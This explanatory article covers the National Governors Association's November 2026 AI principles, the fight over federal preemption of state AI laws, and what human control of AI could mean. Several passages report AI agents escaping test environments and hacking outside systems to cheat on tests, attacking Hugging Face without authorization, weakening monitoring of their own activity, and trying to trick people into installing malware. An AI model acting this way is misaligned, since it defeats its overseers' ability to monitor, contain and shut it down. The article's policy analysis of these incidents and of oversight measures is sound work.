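# The National Governors Association's AI principles of November 2026 and the state laws they defend

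## Who wrote the principles, and the dispute over state AI laws behind them

On November 22, 2026, the National Governors Association, the bipartisan organization of US governors, published a set of principles for governing artificial intelligence. The governors who wrote them want the federal government to handle the national risks of developing advanced AI, and Congress to leave states free to protect consumers, workers and children when people and businesses use it. Congress has passed no general AI law, but state legislatures have passed many narrower ones, on matters such as chatbots and faked images. Since 2025, the Trump administration and its allies in Congress have tried to override a large share of these state laws. The principles are largely a response to those attempts.

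### The association and its Council

The National Governors Association says it was founded in 1908 and brings together the leaders of 55 states, territories and commonwealths. Its staff advise governors' offices, share policy ideas between states, and lobby Congress, the White House and federal agencies. According to the encyclopedia entry *National Governors' Association* (2006), governors settle their positions at two meetings a year, and permanent staff in Washington then try to persuade Congress to preserve the states' power to decide for themselves. The association has therefore long resisted federal overrides, and AI is a recent example.

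A formal position of the National Governors Association usually takes several steps to adopt. According to a resolution of the National Governors Association (2025), task forces of governors drew up that year's federal priorities, the executive committee approved them, and the members adopted them in February 2025. The requirements could be stricter in the 1990s. Under rules in the association's *Proposed Policy Positions and Amendments*, governors needed a two-thirds vote to adopt a policy statement that a committee had amended. But even a position backed by the full membership has little legal effect. The 2025 resolution directed the association's staff to promote the priorities to Congress and the administration. It did not require any governor to change a policy or any legislature to pass a bill. The AI principles likewise do not bind the states, the federal government, or the governors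 who wrote them.

Those governors worked through a smaller body, the Governors Council to Secure American AI Dominance (the Council). Democrats Wes Moore of Maryland and Josh Stein of North Carolina lead it with Republicans Mike Braun of Indiana and Spencer Cox of Utah. Moore chairs the whole association this year, and Braun is its vice chair and chair-elect. All four also sit on the nine-member executive committee. Peck reported in *NGA Announces New Executive Committee, Commemorates the Power of Service* (2026) that the committee has general authority over policy and primary jurisdiction over federalism, the division of power between Washington and the states. So the four have good standing to speak for the association on this subject, but that does not make the other 51 governors co-authors of the principles, and any of them remains free to support a federal override.

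The Council is separate from the similarly named Council of Governors, a panel to which the president appoints ten governors, according to the National Governors Association. That panel deals mainly with the National Guard and homeland defense. Moore and Stein belong to both.

Moore announced the AI group on October 1, 2026, in an interview after an innovation conference in Baltimore. He said that he and Braun would draft a framework together and that other governors from both parties planned to take part. In ABC News' *Wes Moore forms bipartisan governors group on AI, citing federal inaction* (2026), he argued that the White House and Congress had "a unique leadership role" to play, and that because they were not playing it, governors "cannot just sit on our hands."

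Moore was referring to two recent events. Congress had left Washington until after the midterm elections without acting on AI, and that same week President Trump, who has dismissed fears of AI as a "hoax," had met AI executives at the White House and signed a voluntary accord with them. The accord provides for internal and external reviews, and Trump called it "morally binding." Moore called the meeting a "billionaire boys club" and asked who in the room had argued for more transparency or regulation. As a further reason, he said the technology was moving so fast that parts of the executive order on AI he had signed in 2024 were "antiquated now."

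In the month before Moore's announcement, the governors of California, Illinois, Oregon and Virginia issued executive orders on AI or took similar steps. Moore did too, publishing a framework for Maryland on September 22. A press release from his office, *Governor Moore Outlines AI Framework to Protect Marylanders* (2026), gave the absence of federal guardrails as the background. Two days later, ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI* (2026) reported on an appeal that cited risks to national security and infrastructure. States can do little about risks of that size on their own. A governor can regulate how a landlord in Baltimore uses software, but the companies that build the most capable models sell them across the country and abroad. The governors' later proposal to divide the work between Washington and the states follows from that limit.

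### Preemption, floors and ceilings

Preemption occurs when federal law overrides state law. The Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes this possible by ranking federal law above state law. For example, since 1978 Congress has barred states from regulating airline fares, so no state legislature can cap the price of a ticket.

Congress can expressly preempt state law in a statute, as it did with air fares. The Western Governors' Association's *Policy Resolution 2017-01* (2017) describes two ways a federal statute can preempt state law without saying so. If Congress shows that it means to occupy a whole field, every state law in that field is preempted, even those that contradict no federal rule. Otherwise, a state law is preempted only to the extent that it conflicts with federal law. For example, a state rule that chatbots must identify themselves as machines conflicts with no federal statute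 if Congress has passed none on the subject, but it would not survive a statute that reserved all AI regulation to the federal government.

A federal floor is a national minimum that states may exceed. For example, federal law sets the lowest wage that most employers may pay, and a state may require more, as Maryland does. A federal ceiling is a national standard that states may not exceed. For example, a state cannot make manufacturers print a different or longer nutrition panel on packaged food. A weak federal floor leaves stricter state laws in force, but a weak ceiling becomes the most protection that anyone in the country can have. This is why governors who welcome a national AI law still worry about its form.

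### From the moratorium to the White House framework

The first large attempt to override state AI laws would have put no federal rules in their place. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted 215 to 214 to pass the tax and spending package known as the One Big Beautiful Bill, which contained a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state laws that regulate AI. The moratorium would have covered laws already in force as well as new ones. NASCIO, the association of the officials who run state governments' computer systems, asked Congress to reject the provision, arguing that states "have not had the luxury of waiting for federal action."

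Opposition also came from inside the president's party. Seventeen of the 27 Republican governors then in office wrote to Senate Majority Leader John Thune and House Speaker Mike Johnson. In the letter, published by the Republican Governors Association, they praised the bill as a whole but asked the leaders to strip out the one portion that "threatens to undo all the work states have done" against misuse of AI. They defended Arkansas's bans on using a person's likeness without consent and making sexually explicit AI images of real people, and Utah's requirement that businesses disclose when a customer is dealing with AI.

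Cox signed that letter, as did Jeff Landry of Louisiana and Kevin Stitt of Oklahoma, who now sit with him on the association's executive committee. Braun, the Council's other Republican leader, did not sign it. That is weak evidence of what he thinks, but it means he and Cox entered the dispute with different public records.

In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas reworked the moratorium into a condition on federal broadband money. A late compromise to shorten the ban to five years fell apart, and on July 1, 2025, senators voted 99 to 1 to strike the provision from the bill. State officials have treated the vote as agreement with their position. In a statement that November, NASCIO (2025) recalled that state and local groups had raised their concerns "and Congress agreed." The tally overstates that agreement, because Cruz himself voted to strike the moratorium once the compromise had failed, and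 he did not give up on preemption. The vote did show that a ban with no federal protections to replace the state ones could not pass the Senate.

By November 2025 the White House was preparing to act without Congress, while some lawmakers looked for another bill that could carry a moratorium. On November 25 the National Association of Attorneys General sent congressional leaders a letter signed by 36 attorneys general, from 32 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Attorneys general enforce state consumer law, so a moratorium would have taken away tools their own offices use. The signers listed state laws against AI-generated explicit material, deception of voters, rent-setting by algorithm, and spam calls and texts. They also cited the twenty states with comprehensive data privacy laws, most of which let consumers opt out of high-risk automated decisions. They wanted Congress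 to work with the states on federal rules and objected to a blanket ban. The signers included the attorneys general of Maryland, Indiana, North Carolina and Utah, the home states of the Council's four leaders, but voters in all four states elect the attorney general separately from the governor, so the signatures do not commit the governors.

The other side objects to the cost of complying with many laws at once. NIADA's *State AGs send letter to Congress on AI regulations* reports the administration's argument that a patchwork of 50 different state laws would stifle innovation. The argument has some merit for a small company that sells one product nationwide and cannot pay lawyers to follow every legislature. But a strict national law would solve that problem as well as the lenient one the administration wanted.

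Trump signed his executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, in December 2025. The order repealed no state laws, and a president cannot preempt them by executive order because that power lies with Congress. Instead, Trump told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and he threatened to withhold federal broadband funding from states whose AI laws his administration judged too burdensome, a tactic Cruz had tried in the Senate. He also directed his staff to draft legislation. According to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*, a digest its staff prepared for governors, the aim was a "minimally burdensome" national framework that would preempt conflicting state laws.

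Five organizations of state and local officials responded in NASCIO's *Joint Statement on the Presidential Executive Order*, defending years of hearings, drafting and bipartisan lawmaking. The signers included the national organizations of state legislators, cities and mayors, but not the National Governors Association. Individual governors did speak up, including Cox, whose position in February 2026 anticipated the Council's. *Republican governor asserts states' right to legislate AI* (Nextgov, 2026) reports that at a summit in Washington he supported the administration's push for American leadership in AI, but not at the expense of state safety laws, and emphasized the harm that new technologies do to minors.

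The White House delivered its legislative recommendations, the National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, in March 2026. They cover seven areas, including child protection, energy costs, copyright and job training. The seventh is preemption, on which the framework is more precise than the moratorium was. According to the National Governors Association's summary, the White House recommends that Congress override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens." It also recommends that states not regulate AI development at all, on the ground that it concerns interstate commerce and national security. States also should not unduly burden lawful uses of AI or penalize a developer when someone else uses its model to break the law.

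The White House would leave several things to the states:

- laws of general applicability that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud, including laws on AI-generated child sexual abuse material
- zoning and decisions about where AI infrastructure may stand
- rules for a state's own use of AI, in procurement or public services

A fraud statute would survive as a law of "general applicability" because it applies to everyone, whatever tools the fraudster uses. But many of the laws that governors and attorneys general had been defending, such as Utah's disclosure rule, apply specifically to AI, and a court might have to decide whether such a law is an "undue burden" under these terms. The White House also advised Congress against creating a new federal body to write AI rules, preferring to rely on existing regulators and industry-led standards. States would therefore lose their authority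 over AI development, and no new federal regulator would take it up.

Even so, the two sides had moved closer since the moratorium. The White House now accepted that states should keep some powers, and governors such as Cox accepted that Washington should lead on some questions. The Council's name reflects this closeness, since the White House also uses the phrase "American AI dominance", including in the heading of one of the framework's seven parts.

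### The release, between two Congresses

The Council published its principles on Sunday, November 22, nineteen days after the midterm elections. In the press release announcing them, *Governors Call for AI Action* (2026), the National Governors Association said it aimed to make the states' own frameworks consistent and to advise "the incoming Congress" on a federal one. The four leaders also appeared on Bloomberg's weekend program, where they urged Congress to be careful about overriding state AI laws and to work with states on national standards, as Stanciuc reported in *Humans must stay in control* (2026).

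The governors announced the principles at a good time for them. Days earlier, 14 governors and 19 governors-elect had gathered for a forum in Park City, Utah, according to the National Governors Association's *ICYMI* (2026), so many of the people who will have to work under a federal law were new to the job. Democrats had also made large gains in Congress, which Moore attributed partly to an "AI earthquake" among voters. In an interview that week with Mike Allen, a co-founder of the news outlet Axios, he said that the new Congress should treat oversight of AI as an "emergency" in its first 100 hours under Democratic control, as Curi reported in *The people who are supposed to be helping to protect us* (2026). He also tied Washington's inaction to lawmakers who trade stocks. Moore was speaking there as a Democrat and a possible presidential contender, but in the joint announcement with Braun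 and Cox he kept to what governors of both parties could say, that AI "poses both opportunities and risks" and that "humans must stay in control."

On the day of the release, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, said that the outgoing Congress could still pass a federal AI package before the year ended. Charles notes in *Governors Admit They Don't Understand AI* (2026) that the discussion draft behind Obernolte's Great American AI Act would allow three years of federal preemption. The governors had addressed their advice to the next Congress, which would not meet until January, and an override could reach the House floor before then.

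## What the six principles say

The governors set out six principles. In the order that Stanciuc reports them, and in paraphrase, they are:

1. The federal government should address the national and international risks that arise as companies develop AI. States should keep the flexibility to protect people and to govern how people and organizations use AI, within the states' own responsibilities.
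2. Policy should advance innovation and protect the public.
3. Workers who face disruption should get help.
4. Safeguards should match credible, evidence-based risks, and governments should review them regularly as the technology changes.
5. Federal and state rules should not duplicate or contradict each other.
6. Rules should not favor larger companies or keep smaller ones out of the market.

Stanciuc, citing Bloomberg, adds that the governors want independent safety reviews of advanced models and want developers to report serious security breaches and safety incidents. These two requests are more concrete than anything in the list.

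All six principles address governments. Some call mainly for action by Congress, some by state legislatures, and most by both. Developers would have to file incident reports or admit outside reviewers only if Congress or a state legislature passed a law requiring it.

### The roles of Congress and the states

The first principle would require Congress to pass a law on AI development. Charles lists national security, infrastructure and international cooperation as the areas where the governors want federal leadership. For the states, the principle is mostly a request to be left alone, but only within their own responsibilities. Indiana could regulate how its hospitals use a diagnostic system, for example, but not how the Army does.

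Some of the second principle's exact wording is public. Charles quotes it as "Advance innovation AND protect the public," and it applies to both federal and state governments. The governors argue that the United States "will not win the AI technological race" if people doubt that AI is safe or will benefit them. This is an economic case for regulation, which suits a group named for American AI dominance. The argument is plausible, since people tend to avoid products they distrust. But some of the public's hostility comes from fear of losing work or from nearby data centers, and safety rules would do little about either.

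Lawmakers sometimes face a tradeoff, although Cox said in the announcement, "We don't have to choose between innovation and safety." If a state makes hospitals test a diagnostic system for three months before use, patients are safer from its errors but go without any benefits during that time. Under the second principle, lawmakers should care about both effects, but it includes no way to weigh one against the other.

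The third principle does not specify who would help displaced workers or what help they would get, and the governors' comments suggest different answers. In the National Governors Association's announcement, Moore said workers should "have a voice in deployment of new technology," which would put a duty on employers. Braun said states were moving quickly to make their workforces "AI-ready," which would have the state train people. *Protecting Marylanders in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a framework from Moore's office, had already promised workers a voice in how employers use AI, so his comment may reflect Maryland's policy more than a position all four governors share.

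### Evidence for a risk that has not yet happened

The fourth principle affects how early a government may act. Evidence of a risk is plain once an AI system has hurt people. It is harder to show for harms that nobody has yet suffered, which include most of the national risks that the governors want the federal government to handle.

The most obvious evidence is a count of past failures. *AI companies shouldn't wait for failure to build safeguards* (Wray, 2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index, which recorded 233 AI incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025. Some of this 55 percent rise may come from more people using AI and more journalists writing about its failures. The count also doesn't measure how serious the incidents were.

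A larger problem is that a count of past failures is a poor guide to rare disasters. Suppose that some kind of AI disaster has a 1 in 100 chance of happening in any given year. The chance of ten years without such a disaster is about 90 percent (0.99^10), so a government that waited for one before acting would most likely still be waiting after a decade. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, ten years without a disaster rule out only an annual risk above about 26 percent. Even that calculation assumes a constant risk, and AI models change so fast that a clean record from several years ago describes systems that few people still use.

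Lawmakers who want to act sooner have to rely on other kinds of evidence, such as near misses, in which a safeguard fails but little harm follows. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier's Future*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, describes ten weeks in the summer of 2026 when reports emerged of AI agents breaking out of their test environments. The agents had hacked outside systems to cheat on their tests. Aviation regulators study near collisions because they often have the same causes as crashes. An agent's escape is informative for a similar reason, because it proves that the developer's containment did not work. But an escape to cheat on a test does not prove that the later steps toward a catastrophe would follow, such as the agent resisting being shut down.

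Deliberate testing is another source of evidence. A tester can find out whether a model can attack a power company's network by having it attack a copy of one. If the attack succeeds, that is good evidence that the danger exists, though it doesn't show how often anyone would try. A failed attack is weaker evidence, because the tester may not have found the right way to ask. Wray notes that reporting on tests of AI's risks remains sparse compared with reporting on tests of what AI can do.

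The second part of the principle, that safeguards should match the risk, makes the problem easier. It implies that a safeguard that puts a small burden on companies should need less evidence than one that puts a large burden on them. Requiring a company to tell the government about a breakout is a small burden, and a few near misses seem enough to justify it. Four days before the principles were released, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, released recommendations that go much further. According to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026), they would let the state order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

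Newsom's office supports these powers partly by citing dozens of recent near misses in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. A legislator could accept those cases as grounds for a reporting duty and still want more evidence before capping a line of research. Someone who thinks a loss of human control could not be undone would reply that waiting is riskier. Both could cite the governors' fourth principle, because it sets no standard of proof.

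Developers hold most of the evidence, since they run the tests and are the first to learn when one goes wrong. The governors admit that government does not understand AI well enough to regulate it. That admission, which Charles built his headline on and treats as an embarrassment, is a better argument for disclosure than against regulation. If lawmakers may act only on evidence, and companies may keep it to themselves, the companies can largely decide when lawmakers may act. The fourth principle therefore depends on the incident reports and independent reviews that the governors also want.

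Regular review makes it easier to act on incomplete evidence, because lawmakers can later correct a rule that was mistaken or has become outdated, as parts of Moore's 2024 order had. The principle, as Stanciuc paraphrases it, would permit either a date on which the rule expires unless lawmakers renew it or a requirement that officials study the rule every two years. An expiration date favors the rule's opponents, who need only block the renewal vote, while a study requirement favors its supporters, because the rule stays in force if nobody acts.

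### Duplicate and conflicting rules

Two rules conflict when a company cannot obey one without breaking the other, as when one government requires it to delete chat records after 30 days and another requires it to keep them for a year. Duplicate rules require the same thing, so a company can obey both, but doing so takes extra time and money.

Under the fifth principle, governments should avoid both, but it does not specify which government should give way. Supporters of preemption could use it, because the quickest way to remove an overlap between two rules is for Congress to override one of them. The White House made much the same argument when it complained of a patchwork of state laws. The fifth principle is therefore in tension with the first, under which Congress should leave states their flexibility.

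States can reduce duplication without preemption. They can copy one another, as they did with the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on sales and other business dealings that every state has adopted at least in part. The governors seem to intend something like this, since the association presents the principles as a way to promote consistency across state frameworks. A state can also accept compliance with a federal rule in place of its own. California's law on advanced models, SB 53, allows this for incident reports. If a federal reporting standard is at least as strict as California's, state officials may let a developer follow the federal one. The developer then reports once, and California keeps its law in case the federal standard is weakened or repealed.

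Some duplication is also worth keeping. The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general both pursue companies that deceive consumers, and a state can bring a case that the commission lacks the staff or the will to bring. Under a strict reading of the fifth principle, this overlap would be waste. That reading would also cast doubt on federal minimum standards that states may exceed, because a state law that goes beyond the minimum regulates the same conduct. The governors probably didn't mean that, given what they want from Congress, but a lobbyist could still cite their words to argue for it.

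### Why a reporting duty weighs more on a small firm

The sixth principle is about competition. It is hard to put into practice because a duty that applies equally to every company, such as incident reporting, can still cost small companies far more in proportion to their size.

To comply, a company must monitor its systems well enough to notice a serious failure. When something goes wrong, it usually has to pay a lawyer to decide whether the event meets the legal definition of an incident. Engineers then have to reconstruct what happened, write it up before the deadline, and answer the government's questions afterward. Most of the cost is fixed, so it hardly depends on the company's size.

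Suppose, for illustration, that all of this costs $300,000 a year. That is 0.003 percent of revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue, but 3 percent for one with $10 million, for which it could be the difference between a profit and a loss. Deadlines are also harder for small firms to meet. A large developer already has security staff on call at night, but at a firm of fifteen people the engineer who writes the incident report may also have to repair the system.

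Duplication across states makes this worse. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), California, New York and Illinois have all enacted laws covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most capable models. A company operating in all three needs only one monitoring system but may have to learn three definitions of an incident and fill out three forms. A common form would help small firms more than large ones, so the fifth and sixth principles support each other on this point.

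The usual remedy is a threshold that exempts smaller companies. SB 53, as California's legislature passed it in 2025, uses two thresholds. Any developer that has trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, which costs many millions of dollars, must report serious incidents. Only developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue face heavier duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and fines of up to $1 million per violation.

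Thresholds like these make the complaint about the burden on small firms much weaker. A startup that builds a tutoring app on another company's model has not trained a model on that scale, so it would have no incidents to report under SB 53. The burden becomes real when a law also covers smaller companies. Newsom's new recommendations would set baseline safety standards and independent oversight for all AI developers, according to Newsroom America. The effect on small companies would depend on how strict that baseline was.

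Revenue thresholds also have a drawback, because revenue is a poor measure of the danger a company's model poses. A small laboratory with rich investors could train a powerful model before selling anything. Exempting it would satisfy the sixth principle but conflict with the fourth, which ties safeguards to risk. California made a reasonable compromise by using the size of the model to decide who must report and the size of the company to decide how much else it must do. But the reporting duty is weaker for small developers than it looks, because SB 53 sets no fine for them if they ignore it.

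Large developers may also welcome an expensive rule that smaller rivals cannot afford, or point to struggling startups to defeat a rule that would mainly bind the large developers themselves. The sixth principle is useful against the first tactic but less so against the second, because almost any regulation costs a small company something.

### The laws and programs named

The governors refer to groups of people (workers, consumers and children) and to one broad class of law, state rules on how people and organizations use AI. The association names no specific state law or program when it describes the principles in its announcement, and neither Stanciuc nor Charles reports any that the principles name.

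The Republican governors and the attorneys general who wrote to Congress in 2025 were more specific than the Council about what they were defending. Even Moore's framework for Maryland lists dangers including deepfakes, biased systems and unsafe chatbots. The Council's more general wording was probably easier for four governors from two parties to sign.

The principles support a kind of law rather than particular statutes, so readers have to decide case by case whether a statute qualifies. Utah's AI disclosure rule clearly does, because it governs how businesses use the technology. A state ban on sharing faked sexual images of real people also qualifies, because it punishes a use of the technology.

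SB 53 is a much harder case. It protects Californians by regulating the companies that build advanced models, and the governors assign the national risks of development to Washington. At least as Stanciuc paraphrases the first principle, the governors do not ask states to repeal such laws, but the principle offers little support for those laws if Congress decides to override them. Newsom wants Congress to adopt California's framework or else treat it as a floor, but the four governors have not asked Congress to do either.

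### Penalties, deadlines, definitions and an agency

The published accounts of the principles mention no penalties, deadlines or enforcing agency, and they don't define an advanced model or a serious incident. Such gaps are normal in a statement of principles. They leave Congress room to negotiate, and the governors would have found it harder to agree on the size of a fine than on a reporting requirement. But the sponsors of two very different bills could both claim to follow the governors' advice.

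The request that developers report serious incidents could lead to a strict or a lenient law. A strict law might give a company three days to report any case of a model escaping its test environment, with large fines for failing to do so. A lenient one might cover only events that had already killed or injured someone, allow six months, and set no fine. The definition of an incident alone would determine whether companies had to report breakouts like those of the summer of 2026, which harmed few people outside the companies. SB 53 is specific on these points. It generally gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if people are in imminent danger, and it leaves enforcement to the attorney general.

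Even a law that detailed leaves decisions to be made after it passes. SB 53 passed more than a year ago, and California is still deciding how to carry it out. Ziosi and a dozen colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, that these choices will affect AI governance across the country and abroad. Someone would have to do the same work for a federal law. The White House opposes creating a new body for this, and the governors, as far as published accounts show, have not proposed one or named an existing agency.

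Penalties may matter most, because without them a federal reporting duty would bind developers little more than the voluntary accord Trump signed with AI executives in the fall. The Council on Foreign Relations article calls AI companies' voluntary commitments a start, but argues that real safety will require enforceable standards and independent oversight.

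## What "humans must stay in control" can mean

Stanciuc took her headline from the phrase "humans must stay in control," which comes from Moore's statement in the National Governors Association's press release. None of the six principles, as she reports them, mentions human control, and neither do the lines of the document that Charles quotes. Moore introduced the phrase with "We agree," so he meant to speak for other governors too, but he did not explain which humans should control what.

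A legislature would have to settle that before it could turn the phrase into law. The phrase has at least three meanings, and each would lead to a different kind of law:

- Human review: a person examines an AI system's decision about an individual, before or after it takes effect.
- Operator control: the people who run an AI system can correct it or stop it.
- Public control: elected government, rather than the companies, decides how companies develop AI.

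### What Cox and Moore have said about control

Cox used similar language two months before the principles came out. On September 14, 2026, he published an open letter asking Congress for a national framework on the development of frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time. He wrote that AI must be "human-guided" and "human-controlled" for humanity to benefit from it, as Huntsman reported in *Governor Cox Calls On AI Framework* (2026). According to KSL's *Utah governor calls on Congress to create 'framework' for AI safety*, he wanted the framework to include:

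- mandatory reporting of safety incidents
- protection for employees who raise concerns
- independent evaluations of the most advanced models
- a block on the sale of necessary components to China

Cox was responding partly to an incident in which AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, without anyone's authorization. He said he was not calling for a moratorium or for "shutting things down." In the letter he also urged the leading AI companies to "ensure model capability does not outpace controllability," a request for operator control. But his demands to Congress, as KSL reports them, would give officials more information about dangerous models, but not the power to stop one.

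In November, all four governors requested two of the four demands, incident reports and independent evaluations. The published accounts of the principles mention neither the block on sales to China nor the protection for employees. Trade with China is a federal matter, so the governors may have seen little reason to take a position on it. Omitting the protection for employees is a bigger loss, because the company decides what goes into an incident report, and an employee may know more.

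In his Axios interview that same week, Moore said voters hate AI because they fear losing control, as Curi reports. He cited the first chapter of Genesis, in which God gives humanity dominion over the earth, and said that dominion "was given to humanity, not to robots." He also rejected the idea that regulation is about competition with China, calling it "a question of man versus machine."

These remarks are literally about operator control, but much of what Moore objects to is the power some people have over others. Speaking of Nvidia and Trump, he complained of billionaires "sitting in a quiet room by themselves making this decision." He would presumably still object if robots perfectly obeyed a handful of executives, even though humans would then have dominion over the machines.

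### Human review of insurers' decisions

A law on human review has to specify which decisions it covers, who must review them and what the reviewer must look at. It also has to let the reviewer overrule the software. State health insurance laws are among the clearest examples.

Health insurers often decide whether a treatment is medically necessary before they agree to pay for it, and many use software to help. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, forbids the software to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may decide whether care is medically necessary, and they must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The software may not rely solely on data about groups of patients, and state regulators may inspect it.

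Suppose a woman breaks her hip and her doctor asks the insurer to pay for ten more days in a rehabilitation center. The insurer's software predicts from the records of similar patients that she will be ready to leave in four. Without a law like SB 1120, the insurer might deny the request based on that prediction. Under SB 1120, a qualified professional has to read her file before the insurer can deny the request, and may notice that she lives alone, up two flights of stairs.

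Maryland enacted a similar law in 2025, while Moore was governor. It also makes insurers tell the state's insurance commissioner whether they used AI in decisions to refuse care, which should help the state learn how common this is.

Neither law protects everyone in its state. Many large employers pay their workers' medical bills themselves and hire an insurer only to handle the paperwork. Federal law largely bars states from regulating these plans, which cover most Americans who get insurance through an employer. So federal preemption already limits the human review a governor can promise patients, even without a federal AI law.

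California also has good reason to require that a person review each case before care is refused. If insurers let software refuse care and had a person look only at the cases patients appeal, the review would miss nearly all of the software's mistakes. KFF, a health policy research organization, found in *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2023* (2025) that patients appealed fewer than 1 percent of denied claims.

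### Whether reviewers catch the errors

A person can sign a decision without examining it. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong reported in ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 payment claims over two months. Software picked out the claims, and the doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report and said the system helped it pay for routine procedures faster.

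At that speed, the doctors needed about 100 hours for all 300,000 claims. At five minutes per claim, they would have needed 25,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for twelve people. An insurer saves a lot of money if its reviewers hurry. SB 1120 tells reviewers what to consider but sets no minimum time, so a regulator would have to prove that a hurried reviewer had not really considered the required information.

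Even careful reviewers miss errors. Qazi and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomized trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed training in AI that covered how to judge its output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult advice from ChatGPT. Half got the chatbot's ordinary advice. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases.

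The doctors given ordinary advice averaged 84.9 percent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3 percent for those given flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval, about 7 to 21 points). If the doctors had reliably caught the planted errors, the gap should have been much smaller.

The trial was small, and diagnosing a written case is different from reviewing an insurance claim. It also compared good AI advice with bad advice, so the result doesn't show that doctors do better without AI. But in some ways the doctors worked under easier conditions than an insurer's reviewers do. They had more than twelve minutes per case, and no employer who saved money when they agreed with the AI. Someone who reviews the same kind of request every day, though, may get better at spotting a bad recommendation.

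Regulators could try to detect careless review by checking how often reviewers overrule the software, but this number is hard to interpret. If the software makes a mistake in 1 of every 100 cases and reviewers catch every mistake, they overrule it 1 percent of the time. If it makes twice as many mistakes and they catch only half, they still overrule it 1 percent of the time, but one patient in a hundred gets a wrong decision. A better test is to slip cases with known errors into the reviewers' workload and count how many they catch, much as Qazi and colleagues did. SB 1120 doesn't require insurers to do this, but a state that wanted reviewers to do more than sign off could add the requirement.

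### Operator control

To control an AI system, its operator must be able to tell what the system is doing and intervene before it causes serious harm. A law would therefore have to require an off switch, monitoring that the system cannot alter, a person with the authority to shut down even a profitable product, and regular tests of the monitoring and the shutdown process.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains part of this. It requires the makers of systems it considers high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants or helps run the electricity supply, to design them so that the people overseeing them can disregard or reverse an output, or halt the system with a stop button or something similar. The requirement depends on what a system is for. It would not cover a new general-purpose model that breaks out while its developer is still testing it, the kind of incident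 that worried Cox.

California nearly adopted a rule for that situation. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to fully shut down any model they controlled. Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it singled out the largest models even when they weren't used in risky settings. He now recommends giving the state the power to order an emergency shutdown. That power would be of little use if the developer had never built a way to shut its model down.

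Stopping a computer system in time can be difficult even when the system does nothing to prevent it. In 2012 a faulty trading program at Knight Capital, an American brokerage, cost the firm more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission, Knight's staff could not find the cause and made the problem worse by removing code that worked. They had the authority to stop the program but did not understand quickly enough what it was doing.

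AI agents can add to the difficulty by interfering with oversight. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened the monitoring of their own activity. An off switch is little help then, because an operator who sees nothing wrong has no reason to use it.

The operator's staff are another weak point, because an agent that can trick people into installing software might also trick the person who decides whether to shut it down. The New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) cites reports of agents that hacked companies and tried to trick people into installing malicious software. The sponsors were defending laws they had written, and a few reports do not establish how often agents behave this way. Shutting down a model on its developer's computers also does not stop copies running elsewhere, which is why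 SB 1047 covered only models that the developer controlled.

Operator control is therefore a matter of degree, and a developer can lose some of it as its models improve, which is the point of Cox's line about capability and controllability. To make that line enforceable, Congress would have to choose a measure of controllability, such as how often a model evades monitoring in tests, and decide what a company must do when the results get worse.

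### Public control

A law on public control would have to give a public body the power to set safety standards for AI models and keep models that fall short off the market. Congress has given the Food and Drug Administration this kind of power over medical devices, including AI software that helps doctors read scans. A company generally needs the agency's permission to sell such software and must follow federal rules on how to design and test it. Congress has given no regulator the same power over general-purpose models.

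The Trump administration considered something close to it. According to Mondaq's *How AI governance is being built in real time*, reports in May 2026 described a plan to require government clearance before companies released certain frontier models. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, compared the idea to FDA review. Trump's voluntary accord with AI executives is much weaker. Wheeler (2026) argues in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that it lets the companies define the scope of their own oversight.

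Mandatory testing alone does not amount to public control. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework that would require a federal testing center to evaluate each frontier model before its release. The center could not block a release, however, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without waiting for the evaluation. Officials would learn more about the models, but the companies would still decide whether to release them.

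California's SB 53 lies somewhere in between. Large developers write most of the rules themselves, in published safety plans, and the state can fine them for breaking those plans.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, and several dozen allies want Congress to go further. In a letter to Senate leaders two days after Cox's, ARI (2026) and the other signers asked for a law that would "empower the government, not AI companies," to set binding safety standards. They argued that the companies had repeatedly broken the public's trust and had not been open about losing control of unreleased models. The signers included Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative-leaning research group, so the demand has some support beyond the usual AI safety organizations.

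Administration officials take the opposite view, that AI companies should be responsible for the safety of what they build. The companies understand their models better than any agency does, and the four governors admit that government's understanding is poor. Cox conceded in September that "government doesn't get this right often either," though he still wanted officials "at the table."

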